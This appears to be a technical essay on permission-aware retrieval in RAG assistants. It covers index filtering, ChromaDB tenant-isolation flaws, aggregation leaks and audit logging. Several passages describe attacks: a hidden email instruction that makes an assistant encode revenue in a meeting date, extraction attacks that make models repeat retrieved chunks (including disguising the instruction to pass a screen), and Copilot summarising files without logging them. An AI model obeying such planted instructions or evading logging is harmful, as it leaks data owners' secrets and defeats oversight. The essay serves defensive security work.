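*Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) describes how a search by meaning works with an HNSW index. The index arranges the embeddings in layers. The upper layers hold a few embeddings joined by long links, and the bottom layer holds all of them, joined by short links. The search starts at the top, moves to neighbours that are closer to the question, and goes down a layer when no neighbour is closer. On the bottom layer it keeps a list of the best candidates so far, called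 the beam, and examines the neighbours of each one. It then returns the k best candidates from the beam, which usually has room for five to ten times k.

Suppose Sam asks, "How do I ask for a raise?" The search might enter the bottom layer at a chunk about parking, which has a similarity of 0.2 to the question. It might then move to chunks about travel expenses (0.5), salary bands (0.8) and finally "Ask your manager for a pay review" (0.98). With 16 links per embedding and a beam of 100, the search makes roughly 1,600 comparisons, even if the index holds a million chunks.

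The graph links chunks only by meaning and doesn't record who may read them. A chunk about salary bands may be restricted to HR while the chunks linked to it are open to everyone.

### Filtering afterwards

The easiest design to build is post-filtering, which runs the search over everybody's chunks and then removes the ones the user may not read. Suppose the index holds 1,000 chunks and Sam may read 10 of them. If those 10 are no closer to the question than the rest, the chance that none of them is in the top ten is

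990/1000 × 989/999 × … × 981/991 ≈ 0.90

So Sam gets an empty list nine times out of ten, although the index contains ten chunks Sam can read. Even among the 100 nearest chunks, the chance of finding none of Sam's is about 35%. By the k/p rule for late binding, a full list of ten takes about 1,000 candidates, which is the whole index.

The odds are better when Sam's chunks are closer to the question than the other chunks, as with the canteen, and worse when they are further away, as with pay.

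Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026), in *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, measured the effect on 3,600 medical documents split into nine equal groups, with each user allowed to see one. With no filter, eight or nine of the first ten results were forbidden. The search found 28% of the passages it should have found, compared with 44% when the researchers removed the forbidden documents before ranking. Users would probably not recognise the cause and would see only an assistant that knows little. The unusually short lists of results can also reveal that hidden files exist.

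### Filtering beforehand

Pre-filtering identifies the chunks the user may read, then searches only those. This is the best method available for Sam's ten chunks because the system compares the question with only ten embeddings, misses nothing and needs no extra storage. Han and colleagues found that scanning a set of embeddings was faster than walking a graph when the set had fewer than about 3,000.

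The delay grows with the number of chunks the user can read. If Priya can read 400,000 of a million chunks, a scan makes 400,000 comparisons. Late binding, by contrast, was slowest for people with few rights.

For people who may read nearly everything, the system can use post-filtering instead. If Priya could read 80% of the index, an ordinary beam would already hold more than enough readable chunks. Han and colleagues search the shared index and filter the results afterwards when the user may read more than 80% of it. The cases in between are difficult. For example, a department that may read 50,000 chunks out of a million has too many to scan quickly and too few for post-filtering.

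### Filtering during the walk

A third method checks permissions at each step and moves only to chunks the user may read. In Sam's search for advice about a raise, the walk would stop at travel expenses, because the next step goes through the salary bands, which only HR may read. Sam would never reach the page on pay reviews, even though it is open to all staff.

This happens often when permissions are narrow. If Sam may read 1% of the chunks and each chunk has 16 links, about 85% of chunks have no link to anything Sam may read. The system could follow links through forbidden chunks without returning them, but then it would spend most of its time on chunks it will discard.

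ACORN, one of the methods that Han and colleagues tested, gives each embedding extra links so that enough remain after filtering. They measured recall, the share of the true nearest readable chunks that a search returns. The lighter version's recall was below 40%. A version with twelve times as many links reached 94–97%, while a separate index for each role stayed at 99% or more. ACORN's own rule is to add enough links for a search to navigate the chunks that even the most restricted role can read. One role in the test could read only about 42 of a million embeddings, which would have required 23,810 times as many links. The researchers capped the number and let ACORN scan the chunks that very restricted roles could read instead.

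### A separate index for each role

If each role has its own index containing only what that role may read, the search needs no permission filter, and hidden chunks can't shorten the list of results. This takes more storage, because documents that everyone may read, such as the canteen menu, have to be in every index.

Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2025), in *HONEYBEE*, measured the extra storage that separate indexes need, using invented permissions for 1,000 users and 100 roles. One index per role took 3.5 to 7 times the storage of a single shared index. Han and colleagues found 5 to 15 times in their own tests. With one index per role, a person with three roles has to search three indexes and merge the results. Giving each combination of roles its own index avoids this, but in *HONEYBEE*'s tests with users who held several roles, it took 75 to 408 times the storage of a shared index and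 made searches less than twice as fast as one index per role.

For a case between the two extremes, suppose a company has three departments and 10,000 chunks. HR, finance and facilities each have 2,000 chunks that only the department's own staff may read, HR and finance share another 1,000, and all staff may read the remaining 3,000.

| Arrangement | Chunks stored | Indexes HR searches | Indexes finance searches | Forbidden chunks finance meets |
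|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared index | 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 4,000 |
| One index per department | 17,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One index for each of the five sets | 10,000 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Five sets, with the HR–finance set copied into HR's | 11,000 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Five sets, with the HR–finance set merged into HR's | 10,000 | 2 | 3 | 2,000 |

Copying takes extra space, but searches never encounter forbidden chunks. Merging takes no extra space, but a finance search must then find its 1,000 permitted chunks in an index of 3,000, so it needs a beam about three times as wide.

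### Indexes planned around permissions

HoneyBee, Zhong and colleagues' system, looks for a good arrangement automatically. An administrator sets a memory limit and a minimum recall. The software estimates how much search time each split would save and how much memory it would take, then picks splits until it reaches the memory limit. It then records the smallest set of indexes that covers everything each combination of roles may read. When Priya asks a question, the system looks up her indexes, searches each one, removes anything she may not read and merges the results.

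The researchers compared HoneyBee with PostgreSQL's row restrictions, which filter results after the search. When retrieving the top ten results, HoneyBee was up to six times faster and used 1.4 times the memory. For the top 100, it used 1.24 times the memory and was 13.5 times faster, because the shared index needed a search beam of more than 3,000 candidates to find enough results the user was allowed to read.

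These are the best cases, in which permissions followed a tidy hierarchy of departments and offices. HoneyBee gained much less when permissions followed no pattern. It also gained much less when users held up to nine roles, because post-filtering discards few results for people who can read a lot. Real permissions that have built up over years may be closer to the untidy cases. A program generated all the permissions in the study, so a company would have to test HoneyBee with its own permissions.

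VEDA, an index that Han and colleagues proposed in May 2026, divides the data into smaller sets by grouping together chunks that have exactly the same readers, like the five sets in the table. It then copies and merges sets until it has used its storage allowance. It builds graphs for the large sets and scans the small ones.

VEDA also starts with the indexes that contain nothing forbidden to the user, who in this example works in finance. Suppose the tenth-best result so far has a similarity of 0.80. VEDA then makes an ordinary search of the merged HR index. If the tenth-nearest chunk there, forbidden or not, has a similarity of only 0.75, anything further away would be worse, so the search can stop. VEDA widens the beam only if that chunk has a similarity above 0.80. In the tests, at least 68% of visits to mixed indexes ended without the wider search.

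VEDA's own developers report that it was on average 9 to 43 times faster than HoneyBee on three collections of between 212,000 and two million embeddings. They also ran the comparison with only 1.1 times the basic storage, and say VEDA's advantage is largest when storage is tight. The idea seems sound, but the size of the gain would depend on the company.

Neither design solves the problem of stale permissions. Both work only if the system has a correct record of who may read what, and if rearranging the index is practical when that record changes. Han and colleagues list handling withdrawn permissions as future work.

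### What carries over from keyword search?

Vector search broke one part of the older design, the quick selection of matches the user may read, which HoneyBee and VEDA attempt to rebuild. The other parts still work: copying the ACLs into the index, looking up a person's groups at query time, and making a final check with the source system. HoneyBee's two steps also resemble the combination Leyba recommended in 2006, a broad selection by stored permissions followed by an exact check.

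Zhong and colleagues treat the document as the unit of permission, so every chunk has the same permissions as its document. A system can copy the ACL onto each chunk, as with Azure AI Search, or give each chunk the document's identifier and keep one ACL per document. The second way is safer when permissions change. If HR removes the all-staff group from the PDF of Pay 2026 and the update fails after twenty of its thirty chunks, copied ACLs leave ten chunks open to all staff. With one ACL per document, the change applies to all thirty chunks or to none. In both designs, the filter should hide any chunk with no ACL from everyone. A filter that returns chunks unless their ACL excludes the user would show that chunk to all 900 employees.

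Separate indexes make such a change slower because the system has to move the thirty chunks from the all-staff index to the HR index. If it adds them to the HR index before deleting them from the all-staff index, Sam can still find them in the meantime. If it deletes them first, Priya briefly cannot find them, which is the safer mistake. When a person changes departments, the system only has to send that person's questions to different indexes.

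Text that the system writes also needs an access rule. A summary of the HR folder may draw on both the pay list and the page of office holidays. If the summary inherits the holiday page's ACL, all staff can read any salary range it includes. Only people who may read every source should be able to read the summary, unless somebody has checked what it contains.

### Following links between facts

Some RAG systems also keep a graph of facts, in which people, companies and projects are points and the statements about them are links. This graph is separate from the one HNSW uses to find neighbours. The system searches by meaning for a few starting chunks, then follows links from the names in them to collect related facts. Developers can easily check permissions on the starting chunks but forget to check them on the related facts.

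Suppose Sam asks who approved the new canteen contract. The vector search applies the ACLs correctly and returns an announcement open to all staff, which names Reyes. The system then follows links from Reyes to other facts, including a salary of 84,000 from Pay 2026, without checking permissions again. If each fact links to ten others, following links for two steps puts about 100 facts at risk, and three steps about 1,000.

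Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe a defence called Retrieval Pivot, which checks authorisation at every step through the graph. Checking only the final list would remove the salary, but it could still leak other information. Suppose a confidential memo says that the company plans to buy its caterer with a loan from a bank. The canteen menu names the caterer, and an old press release names the bank. If the system follows links through the memo and removes it only at the end, a question about the caterer returns both the menu and the press release. Sam is allowed to read both, but seeing them together hints at a connection recorded only in the memo. Checking at every step stops the search at the memo, before it reaches the bank.

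### Can a language model decide who may read what?

ACLs are tedious to maintain, so some researchers have tried describing each role in ordinary language and using a language model to decide who can see what. *ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) tested this with *Dungeons & Dragons*, a fantasy game in which each spell is available only to certain kinds of character. The researchers stored 603 spell descriptions and wrote 389 questions as if from players, 261 of which the system should refuse. A wizard, for example, should get an answer about Fireball but not about a healing spell.

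In ARBITER, a model reads the question and the role descriptions, picks the roles whose holders might ask it, and checks whether the user has one of them. The system adds the user's role to the question before searching. After the model writes an answer, a second program checks it against the retrieved text, and the model then judges whether this user should see it.

With the best of the four models, ARBITER was right 85% of the time, compared with 91% for a plain filter that matched the player's role against the tags on each spell. Refusing every question would have been right 67% of the time. The researchers' other figures imply that ARBITER let through about 24 of the 261 forbidden questions and the plain filter about 5. ARBITER also refused about 35 of the 128 questions it should have answered.

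The comparison is probably unfair to the plain filter. Some of its failures occurred because the model that wrote the answers had been trained on the game's public rules and could answer without retrieving them. A model could not do this with Pay 2026 unless the company had trained it on the file.

Much stronger models are available now than the small ones in the test, and they would very likely make fewer mistakes. But better judgement can't make up for the fact that the model never sees the ACL. It has to infer from a description of HR or finance whether a person may read a file, and no role description will mention that only the finance director can open a particular spreadsheet. A person can also rephrase a refused question. If each new wording had the same 9% chance of getting through, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 38% of the time.

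Lorenzo and colleagues present ARBITER as an addition to role-based permissions and acknowledge that its error rate is too high for classified or tightly regulated material. They did not measure delay, although the system passes each question through five stages. A model of this kind might be more useful for finding files whose permissions look too wide, because a mistake would then waste a minute of an administrator's time rather than expose somebody's salary.

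### Can the embeddings themselves carry the permissions?

Another proposal is to disguise the embeddings with a secret key for each group, so that a search finds only chunks disguised with the same key. In the two-number example, "Annual base pay by employee" is at (4, 2) and the question "What are people earning?" is at (3, 1), and their similarity is 0.99. If the HR key is a quarter turn anticlockwise, it moves the pay text to (−2, 4). When Priya asks the question, the same key moves it to (−1, 3), so the similarity is still 0.99. If the facilities key is a half turn, it moves the same question from Sam to (−3, −1), and the similarity to the pay text drops to 0.14.

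Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and with so many dimensions, giving each group its own random rotation leaves almost no similarity between groups. Another version adds an extra number of size M in a position reserved for the group. The original similarity is always between −1 and 1. For two texts in the same group, the extra numbers add M² to the sum of products, so the total is at least M² − 1. For texts in different groups, the extra numbers are in different positions and add nothing, so the total is at most 1. Any M² above 2 therefore ranks every chunk in the user's group ahead of every other chunk, whatever they are about.

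Nouyep and colleagues tested three published methods of this general kind, and a combination of two of them. None put a forbidden result in any top ten, and all found as many of the right passages as pre-filtering did. But the methods only push forbidden chunks down the ranking. Each group in the test had 400 documents, so there were always enough permitted results to fill the top ten. If Sam's group had six chunks and the search returned ten, the last four would come from other groups. A builder would also need to set a minimum score to keep those out.

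The disguise is also easy to undo for someone who knows a few hundred embeddings in both their original and disguised forms. In the two-number example, one pair is enough, because seeing (4, 2) become (−2, 4) reveals the quarter turn. For embeddings of 384 to 1,024 numbers, the researchers needed 200 to 400 pairs to recover the originals accurately enough to reproduce at least 80% of the search results. An attacker could then try to turn the recovered embeddings back into text. With 200 to 1,800 pairs, depending on the method, the researchers could also forge questions that the search accepted as coming from another group.

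These attacks only work if the attacker gets the pairs by colluding with the company that runs the database, and a forger also has to send a disguised question directly to the search. But that company can learn which chunks belong together without help. Grouping the stored embeddings by closeness recovered the nine groups perfectly or almost perfectly.

This weakens the main argument for the method, which is that the database can enforce permissions without holding any record of them. The method also relies on a trusted server to keep the keys and choose the right one for each user. A company with such a server could just as well use it to apply an ordinary filter.

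### What went wrong in ChromaDB?

Post-filtering gives poor results even when the software has no bugs. In contrast, the flaws that the AI security company HiddenLayer published on 12 June 2026 came from missing checks in ChromaDB. A ChromaDB server can hold the data of several tenants, meaning customers or departments that share the server. Each tenant keeps its chunks in collections, and each collection has a long identifier.

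HiddenLayer's *Cross-Tenant Data Access via IDOR in Collection Lookup* (2026) shows that ChromaDB checks which tenant a collection belongs to when a request gives the collection's name, but not when it gives the collection's identifier. The developers skipped the check deliberately, explaining in a code comment that an identifier already points to exactly one collection, so "we don't need to filter databases". That reasoning is correct for finding the collection, but it doesn't establish whether the user is allowed to open it. Any logged-in user who has the identifier can read, change or delete another tenant's data. The collection is protected only by the difficulty of guessing its identifier, just as an unlinked file on a public web server in 1996 was protected only by the difficulty of guessing its address.

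ChromaDB's permission system did not make up for this. According to HiddenLayer's *RBAC Authorization Bypass* (2026), the only built-in role checker tests whether a user may read at all, but not whose data, because it ignores the tenant name in each request. A customer could write a better checker, but HiddenLayer's *V1 API Tenant Isolation Bypass via Null Tenant/Database Context* (2026) describes older commands, which administrators can't turn off, that pass an empty tenant name to any checker. HiddenLayer also found the identifier flaw in a newer version of the software written in another programming language, including the part that it says ChromaDB's own cloud service uses.

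HiddenLayer rated each flaw 8.8 out of 10 for severity. It first wrote to ChromaDB on 17 February, tried several other channels until April and got no reply. OSV's *CVE-2026-45830* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, lists versions 0.4.17 to 1.5.9 as affected and gave no fixed version when it was last updated on 28 October.

In many companies an employee could not exploit these flaws directly, because only the assistant's server logs in to the database. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45832* says that people who are not logged in cannot use the flaw in the older commands, and that the flaw does not let an attacker run programs. It recommends allowing only trusted machines to connect to ChromaDB. The danger is greater where several customers or departments have their own logins on one server.

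A company that builds one index per role is exposed in the same way. Even if its chunks are in the right collections, the separation holds only if something checks who may open each collection. An administrator can test this in a few minutes by creating a collection as one tenant, copying its identifier, and requesting it while logged in as another. Until ChromaDB blocks that request, tenants who must not see each other's data need separate servers.

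## What can an AI answer reveal that a list of results could not?

Sam reads an AI answer without opening the file, so the server that stores the file makes no second permission check. The answer is also new text without Pay 2026's ACL, so no server controls where it goes next. Sam can email it, read it out in a meeting or save it in a folder that all staff can open.

An AI answer can expose private data even when every access control list is correct. For example, Priya may be allowed to read the whole pay list, but an assistant could use it to draft an email for her to people who aren't allowed to see it.

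### Whose permissions should the assistant check?

An assistant normally checks the permissions of the person who asks the question. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) argue in *Position* that it should check the permissions of everyone who will receive the answer, an approach they call participant-aware access control. Under this rule, if Priya replies to Sam and copies in the finance director, the assistant may use only documents that all three can read.

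Suppose the same three people meet to plan a new canteen, and an assistant answers their questions on a shared screen:

| Document | Priya may read | Finance director may read | Sam may read | Usable in the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor plans | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Canteen contract | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pay 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Budget forecast | No | Yes | No | No |
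| Repair log | No | No | Yes | No |

The assistant can use only the documents that all three people have permission to see, here two out of five. If the finance director asked the same questions alone, it could use four.

An engine that stores ACLs in its index can apply the rule by adding one condition per participant to the query:

```
canteen AND groups:(priya OR hr OR all-staff)
        AND groups:(director OR finance OR all-staff)
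        AND groups:(sam OR facilities OR all-staff)
```

If the contract's ACL names Priya, the director and the facilities group, the contract meets all three conditions. If the assistant instead looked for a group that all three people belong to, it would find only all-staff, which the ACL does not list, and would wrongly leave the contract out.

The participants may include people who are not in the room. When a document has several writers, Bhatt and colleagues want the system to check everyone who can read it before the assistant helps with the text. For a meeting, the system would check everyone who can read the chat or the notes. If Sam leaves early, the assistant can start using Pay 2026 only if Sam also loses access to the rest of the chat.

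### What does the rule cost?

Adding a participant can shrink the set of files the assistant can use but never enlarge it. If every participant could read a random 80% of the files, two people would have 64% in common and ten people about 11%. Colleagues' permissions overlap much more than that, but a large meeting across departments may still leave the assistant with little except all-staff documents. An email to a customer is the extreme case, since an outsider can open almost no internal files.

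Bhatt and colleagues therefore allow an exception. An assistant that sends emails by itself must leave out anything a recipient is not allowed to read, but if Priya reviews each draft, the assistant can ask for her consent to use a particular document.

Asking a user to approve the use of a source protects her better than showing her the draft. In the paper's example, an email with hidden instructions makes the assistant suggest meeting on 7 May because a project's revenue is $7 million. The sender can work out the revenue from the date, but the user sees nothing odd in the draft. A request to use the revenue figures to arrange a meeting would look strange to her. But someone who gets many such requests a day will probably start approving them without reading.

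The rule doesn't consider purpose either. Priya and the finance director may both read Reyes's salary, but it doesn't belong in an answer about what to buy Reyes for a birthday. *Privacy Conductor* (2026), a proposal for retrieval systems, starts from contextual integrity, a theory that defines privacy as information flowing in ways that suit the context. The theory describes each flow by the person concerned, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. An ACL covers little more than the recipient. But somebody has to decide what suits each context, and researchers have had to take those norms from legislation or surveys.

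### Why does the rule cover fine-tuned models?

Some companies fine-tune a model by training it further on their own documents. Reyes's salary may then end up in the model's weights, where no ACL applies. A search can select different chunks for Priya and Sam, but both use the same weights. Bhatt and colleagues note that during ordinary use, a model can repeat a training document word for word or paraphrase it.

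They conclude that a person should be able to use a fine-tuned model only if that person may read every document in its training set. They found weaker protections inadequate. A filter that looks for sensitive patterns in answers can't tell whether an answer came from a file the user isn't allowed to read. Adding noise during training limits what the model reveals about a single record, but a pay policy may appear in many documents, and enough noise to hide them all would make the model useless.

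A single restricted file therefore shuts out everyone without permission to read it. Suppose a company has 20 people in HR, 30 in finance and 50 in facilities. Each department has 2,000 documents of its own, HR and finance share another 1,000, and everyone can read 3,000 more.

| Who may use the model | Training documents | People | Document–reader pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3,000 | 100 | 300,000 |
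| Facilities | 5,000 | 50 | 250,000 |
| HR and finance | 4,000 | 50 | 200,000 |
| Finance | 6,000 | 30 | 180,000 |
| HR | 6,000 | 20 | 120,000 |

If an administrator says who should get the model, the software can collect every document that all of them may read. Otherwise, Bhatt and colleagues suggest choosing the combination of readers and documents with the most document–reader pairs. Here that produces a model for everyone, trained on none of the departments' own files. Finding the best combination exactly can take too long, so they try the group of readers on each existing ACL. Microsoft sells a version of this as Copilot Tuning.

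The rule depends on accurate access control lists (ACLs). If Pay 2026 is open to all 900 employees by mistake, the rule allows the assistant to use it in any internal meeting and the company to train any model on it. Bhatt and colleagues leave incorrect and changing permissions to future work. Changing permissions are awkward to handle because when Sam loses access to one training document, Sam should also lose access to the whole model.

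### Can permitted documents add up to a secret?

Suppose Sam may read three documents but not Pay 2026. The March budget lists 420,000 in total annual salaries for the five facilities staff, and the April budget lists 336,000 for four. According to an announcement, Reyes left the team on 1 April. If nobody else's pay changed, Reyes earned 420,000 − 336,000 = 84,000.

A list of results would show Sam three dull files, and Sam would have to think of subtracting one total from the other. An assistant asked "What did Reyes earn?" can find all three files and do the subtraction. Participant-aware access control would not prevent this, because everyone is allowed to read each source.

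Database researchers have studied for decades how a user can combine answers to learn something they should not know. *Secure Databases* (1979) describes a user who learns a little from each of a series of questions. The database has failed once the user knows a fact they should not. *NCSC Technical Report*, a 1996 study by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, separates two versions of the problem.

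An AI answer can reveal links between facts. A company may not mind who sees a list of its employees or a list of its salaries, but the link between a name and a salary is sensitive. A database designer can protect that link by storing it separately and restricting access to it.

The second concerns quantity. The traditional example is an intelligence agency's telephone book, in which each entry is harmless but the whole book is secret. Agencies wanted such a rule because staff needed individual numbers to do their jobs, but Ashby and colleagues knew of no effective way to enforce it and noted that some researchers considered it unsound. Motro, Marks and Jajodia (1994), in *Aggregation in Relational Databases*, had proposed a more precise approach, in which the owner names specific secrets and the database limits how much it discloses about each.

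Ashby and colleagues also observed that people can deduce a secret just as well whether or not the database ever held it. Deleting Pay 2026 would not stop Sam from working out Reyes's salary from the budgets. Many researchers had simplified the problem by assuming that people reason only from the database's contents, but people also use common knowledge. A language model supplies much of that knowledge itself.

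### Does any method prevent it?

No known general method prevents AI answers from revealing information by combining files. According to *Database Security* (2010), a history of the field, researchers showed that the general problem was unsolvable, and adding more controls made a database increasingly unusable. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) still calls it "genuinely unsolved in the general case". There are too many combinations to check in advance, since 10,000 files form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three.

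Making the data less precise can protect a particular secret. If the company rounds the salary totals to the nearest 50,000, Sam sees 400,000 and 350,000 and can conclude only that Reyes earned between 0 and 100,000. But then managers cannot use those figures to plan a budget.

A company can also forbid certain combinations of documents and record which documents went into each answer. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* reports that a monitor that tracked these dependencies raised compliance with policy from 48% to 93%. Such a monitor can enforce only the policies somebody has written, and few companies would think to write one about combining consecutive budgets.

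In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) split information among several AI assistants. One could match customer numbers to names, another had purchase records, and a third had insurance claims. Together, their answers could show that a customer named John had no diagnosed heart condition but had bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, so he was probably worried about his heart.

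The researchers tested 119 scenarios, which included both harmful and harmless combinations:

| Defence | Sensitive questions refused | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Each assistant reasons step by step about the question | 31–39% with two of the three models | 64–76% |
| Each assistant also guesses what the questioner is trying to learn | 89–97% | 53–62% |
| Assistants share their past replies, and any one can veto an answer | 86–90% | 66–70% |

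The veto is the best compromise, but roughly a third of the harmless tasks still failed. The attacker was given a correct plan for combining the answers, so an ordinary curious employee would probably have less success. But assistants using the stronger defences were given information about what was sensitive, and a company would have to work that out for itself. Shared records also wouldn't help if Sam and a colleague each asked half of the questions and compared the answers in person.

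An assistant can also leak private information through its web searches. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) studies research agents that read private files and search the web in the same task. Someone who sees only the searches may be able to piece together what the files contain. Suppose an assistant looks up a caterer's accounts, then merger law, then a bank's lending rates. No single search reveals much, but together they suggest a plan to buy the caterer. The researchers trained a model with a penalty whenever a simulated observer learned something from its searches, and it leaked less and got better at research.

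### How much of its collection will an assistant repeat?

A membership test shows only whether a collection contains a document. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) treats it as more serious when an attacker can recover the text. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measures how much text six published attacks could extract from RAG systems.

Each attack combines a question that makes the system retrieve certain chunks with an instruction that tells the model to repeat them. The researchers tried the attacks on 14 language models, six of them in the main tests, with collections of scientific papers, medical texts, financial questions and Enron emails. Each attack used 200 questions. If a system retrieves ten chunks at a time, 200 questions can fetch at most 2,000 different chunks. The leakage score is the share of that maximum, not of the whole collection,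 that the attacker obtained.

In tests on the Enron emails, PoR explores the collection by keyword, while RAG-Thief tries to continue the text it has already extracted.

| Model and attack | New chunks retrieved, as share of maximum | Questions that caused a leak | Product of the two | Measured leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, PoR | 88.4% | 100% | 88.4% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5.1, PoR | 85.7% | 99.0% | 84.8% | 83.2% |
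| GPT-5.1, RAG-Thief | 57.6% | 4.0% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, PoR | 75.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3, RAG-Thief | 74.8% | 97.3% | 72.8% | 64.4% |

Multiplying the table's first two percentages roughly predicts the leakage, so the two parts of an attack work almost independently. One failed attack is weak evidence that a model is safe. GPT-5.1 resisted RAG-Thief but leaked nearly everything to PoR, while DeepSeek-V3 did the reverse.

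Models that were better at following instructions tended to leak more. The correlation was 0.58, so this ability accounts for about a third of the variation in leakage between models. Leakage also rose with faithfulness, the degree to which an answer sticks to the retrieved passages. Companies want faithful answers because they contain fewer made-up claims, but a model that stays close to its sources is also more likely to reproduce them. Summarising the passages before the model saw them reduced leakage but also made the answers less faithful.

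The researchers then tested defences on the financial collection with DeepSeek-V3. One attack leaked 57.5% without a defence and 0.2% when a second model screened the questions. The screen probably caught words such as "repeat" and "verbatim", because disguising the instruction as a harmless logical task raised leakage to 59.6%. A further check that blocked answers too similar to the retrieved text reduced leakage to 26.5%.

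These attacks matter less to a company that filters by permission before the search. If Sam's questions can't retrieve Pay 2026, no instruction can make the model repeat it. The remaining risk is that someone with permission to ask, such as a customer using a support chatbot or an employee about to join a competitor, will copy a great deal.

### How many protection studies measure leakage?

Few studies test that situation. *Protection Is Not One Event*, the October 2026 survey that also covered row restrictions, sorted 118 papers on protecting RAG systems by what each mainly measured:

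| Main measurement | Papers |
|---|---|
| Resistance to tampering, or correct attribution of answers to sources | 47 |
| Whether the system withholds forbidden documents | 26 |
| Whether someone can prove that a system used a document | 18 |
| Protected wording or personal details in answers | 14 |
| Reconstruction of documents by other routes, such as embeddings | 7 |
| A mathematical privacy limit or a statistical substitute | 6 |

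Only 21 of the 118 papers (17.8%) mainly measured whether protected content got out through answers or reconstruction. The share rises to 30% without the 47 papers in the first row, which are mostly not about secrecy. The way these studies model attackers is a bigger weakness. Only 16 papers considered a user with permission to search, and only 11 let an attacker ask several questions and adapt to the replies. Yet 108 papers reported that their method improved protection.

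The survey's experiment shows what such tests can miss. The researchers added a filter that removed any run of eight words matching a protected source, and copying of longer passages fell to zero. But an attacker who could ask three questions and adapt them still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model. In the case of Pay 2026, the filter would miss "Reyes earns 84,000" because it is only three words long.

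In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to control what a model does with text it has already read. They compared the model's internal activations with and without a description of the user's permissions, and found that the differences lay mostly along a few directions. They then trained small adjustments along those directions for each permission level. On questions about hospital records, between 0% and 2.5% of answers disclosed something the user should not have seen.

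At 2.5%, one answer in forty leaks, so this does not replace keeping a forbidden document away from the model. It might help when a single chunk mixes permitted and forbidden details. For example, Sam may be entitled to see one row of the pay list, but the chunk that contains it has about 35 rows.

### Who may read an answer saved as a file?

A saved answer can have wider permissions than its sources, just like a folder summary that the system writes for itself. Suppose Priya uses an assistant to write a memo from Pay 2026 about next year's pay budget, then saves the memo in a project folder. If the memo takes on the folder's permissions, the whole project team can read it, even though the assistant checked Priya's permissions correctly. If Sam is on the team, the assistant can also use the memo to answer Sam's questions.

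Bhatt and colleagues' rule would require the assistant to check the permissions of everyone who can read the folder before it wrote the memo. But if Priya first saved the memo privately and shared it a week later, that check would have covered only her. The software could keep a list of the memo's sources with the file and compare permissions again whenever somebody adds a reader. Priya would sometimes need to override a warning, because the list wouldn't show whether she had removed the sensitive figures.

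Agents create more files of this kind. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, notes that they produce intermediate material before they answer, and that this material can also contain sensitive data. An agent preparing the memo might copy the salaries into a temporary table that nobody remembers to delete.

### What does the audit log record?

A server can log each person who opens a file. Someone who gets the file's contents from an assistant may never open it, so the assistant's log becomes the main evidence of who learned what. Microsoft says Copilot's audit records list the files used for each answer, their sensitivity labels and any access that a policy blocked. Microsoft logs this as a Copilot interaction, not as an ordinary file access, so an investigator who checks only file accesses would miss the employees who learned about Pay 2026 through Copilot.

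For a time in 2025, checking the Copilot records might not have helped either. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes how Zack Korman, who works at the security training company, found on 4 July that Copilot could summarise a file without recording it in the log if the user asked it not to link to the file. Korman noticed the gap by chance while testing another product, so ordinary users had probably caused it too. He later learned that Michael Bargury of Zenity had reported the same fault a year earlier.

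Microsoft finished fixing the fault on 17 August. It rated the flaw "important" but told Korman that it would not issue a CVE, the public identifier for a software flaw, because customers had nothing to install. It also had no plans to notify them. But anyone who had relied on the logs in an investigation or a lawsuit needed to know that the records might be incomplete, and the fix would not by itself fill the old gaps.

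Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes the fault more narrowly, as a record that existed but lacked the file's name. Either way, searching the log for "Pay 2026" would have found nothing. The writer repeated Korman's request after the fix, and the log listed the files.

A second logging gap appeared soon afterwards. Datadog Security Labs found that from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents, did not log four kinds of administrative event, including some changes to who could use an agent. Microsoft had corrected this by 5 October, but logging for two of the four later became unreliable again.

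A complete log still doesn't show what a person learned. It can show that Copilot read Pay 2026 for Sam, but not whether the answer included a salary. To find that out, an investigator needs the text of the conversation, which Microsoft stores separately in the user's mailbox. Microsoft may charge extra for logs of other companies' AI tools, which it keeps for 180 days.

Good records also carry a legal risk. Office 365 for IT Pros relays a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if a log shows Copilot consulted a file, the other side in a lawsuit may demand the file, even if Copilot used it only briefly.

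An administrator can repeat Korman's test in a few minutes by planting a file, asking the assistant to summarise it without a link, and checking whether the log names the file. Finding out how Sam learned Reyes's salary from the budgets would take more work. The log might list both budgets and the announcement, but they would not trigger an alert for restricted files, because Sam was entitled to read all three.

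## What changes when a retrieved file can carry instructions?

Permission-aware search keeps people from finding documents they aren't allowed to read. It hardly matters who wrote a document that only appears in a list of results, because it can't do anything by itself. But a language model may treat a sentence in a document as an instruction, which gives the document's author some control over what the assistant does for the reader.

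### The older danger in a hostile file

Search engineers did distrust documents in one respect, because an engine has to open a file to index it and an attacker can design a file that takes over the program opening it. In *System and method for secure full-text indexing*, a patent application that Microsoft filed in 2005, Gursky, Peltonen and Samsonov (2006) warned that documents from the internet "should not be trusted". They considered email especially risky because it arrives without any action by the user.

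The weak point was the filter, the program that extracts plain text from a format such as PDF. Filters were complicated, came from many authors and often contained errors. A file that exploited one of these errors could take control of the indexing process, which had access to users' files.

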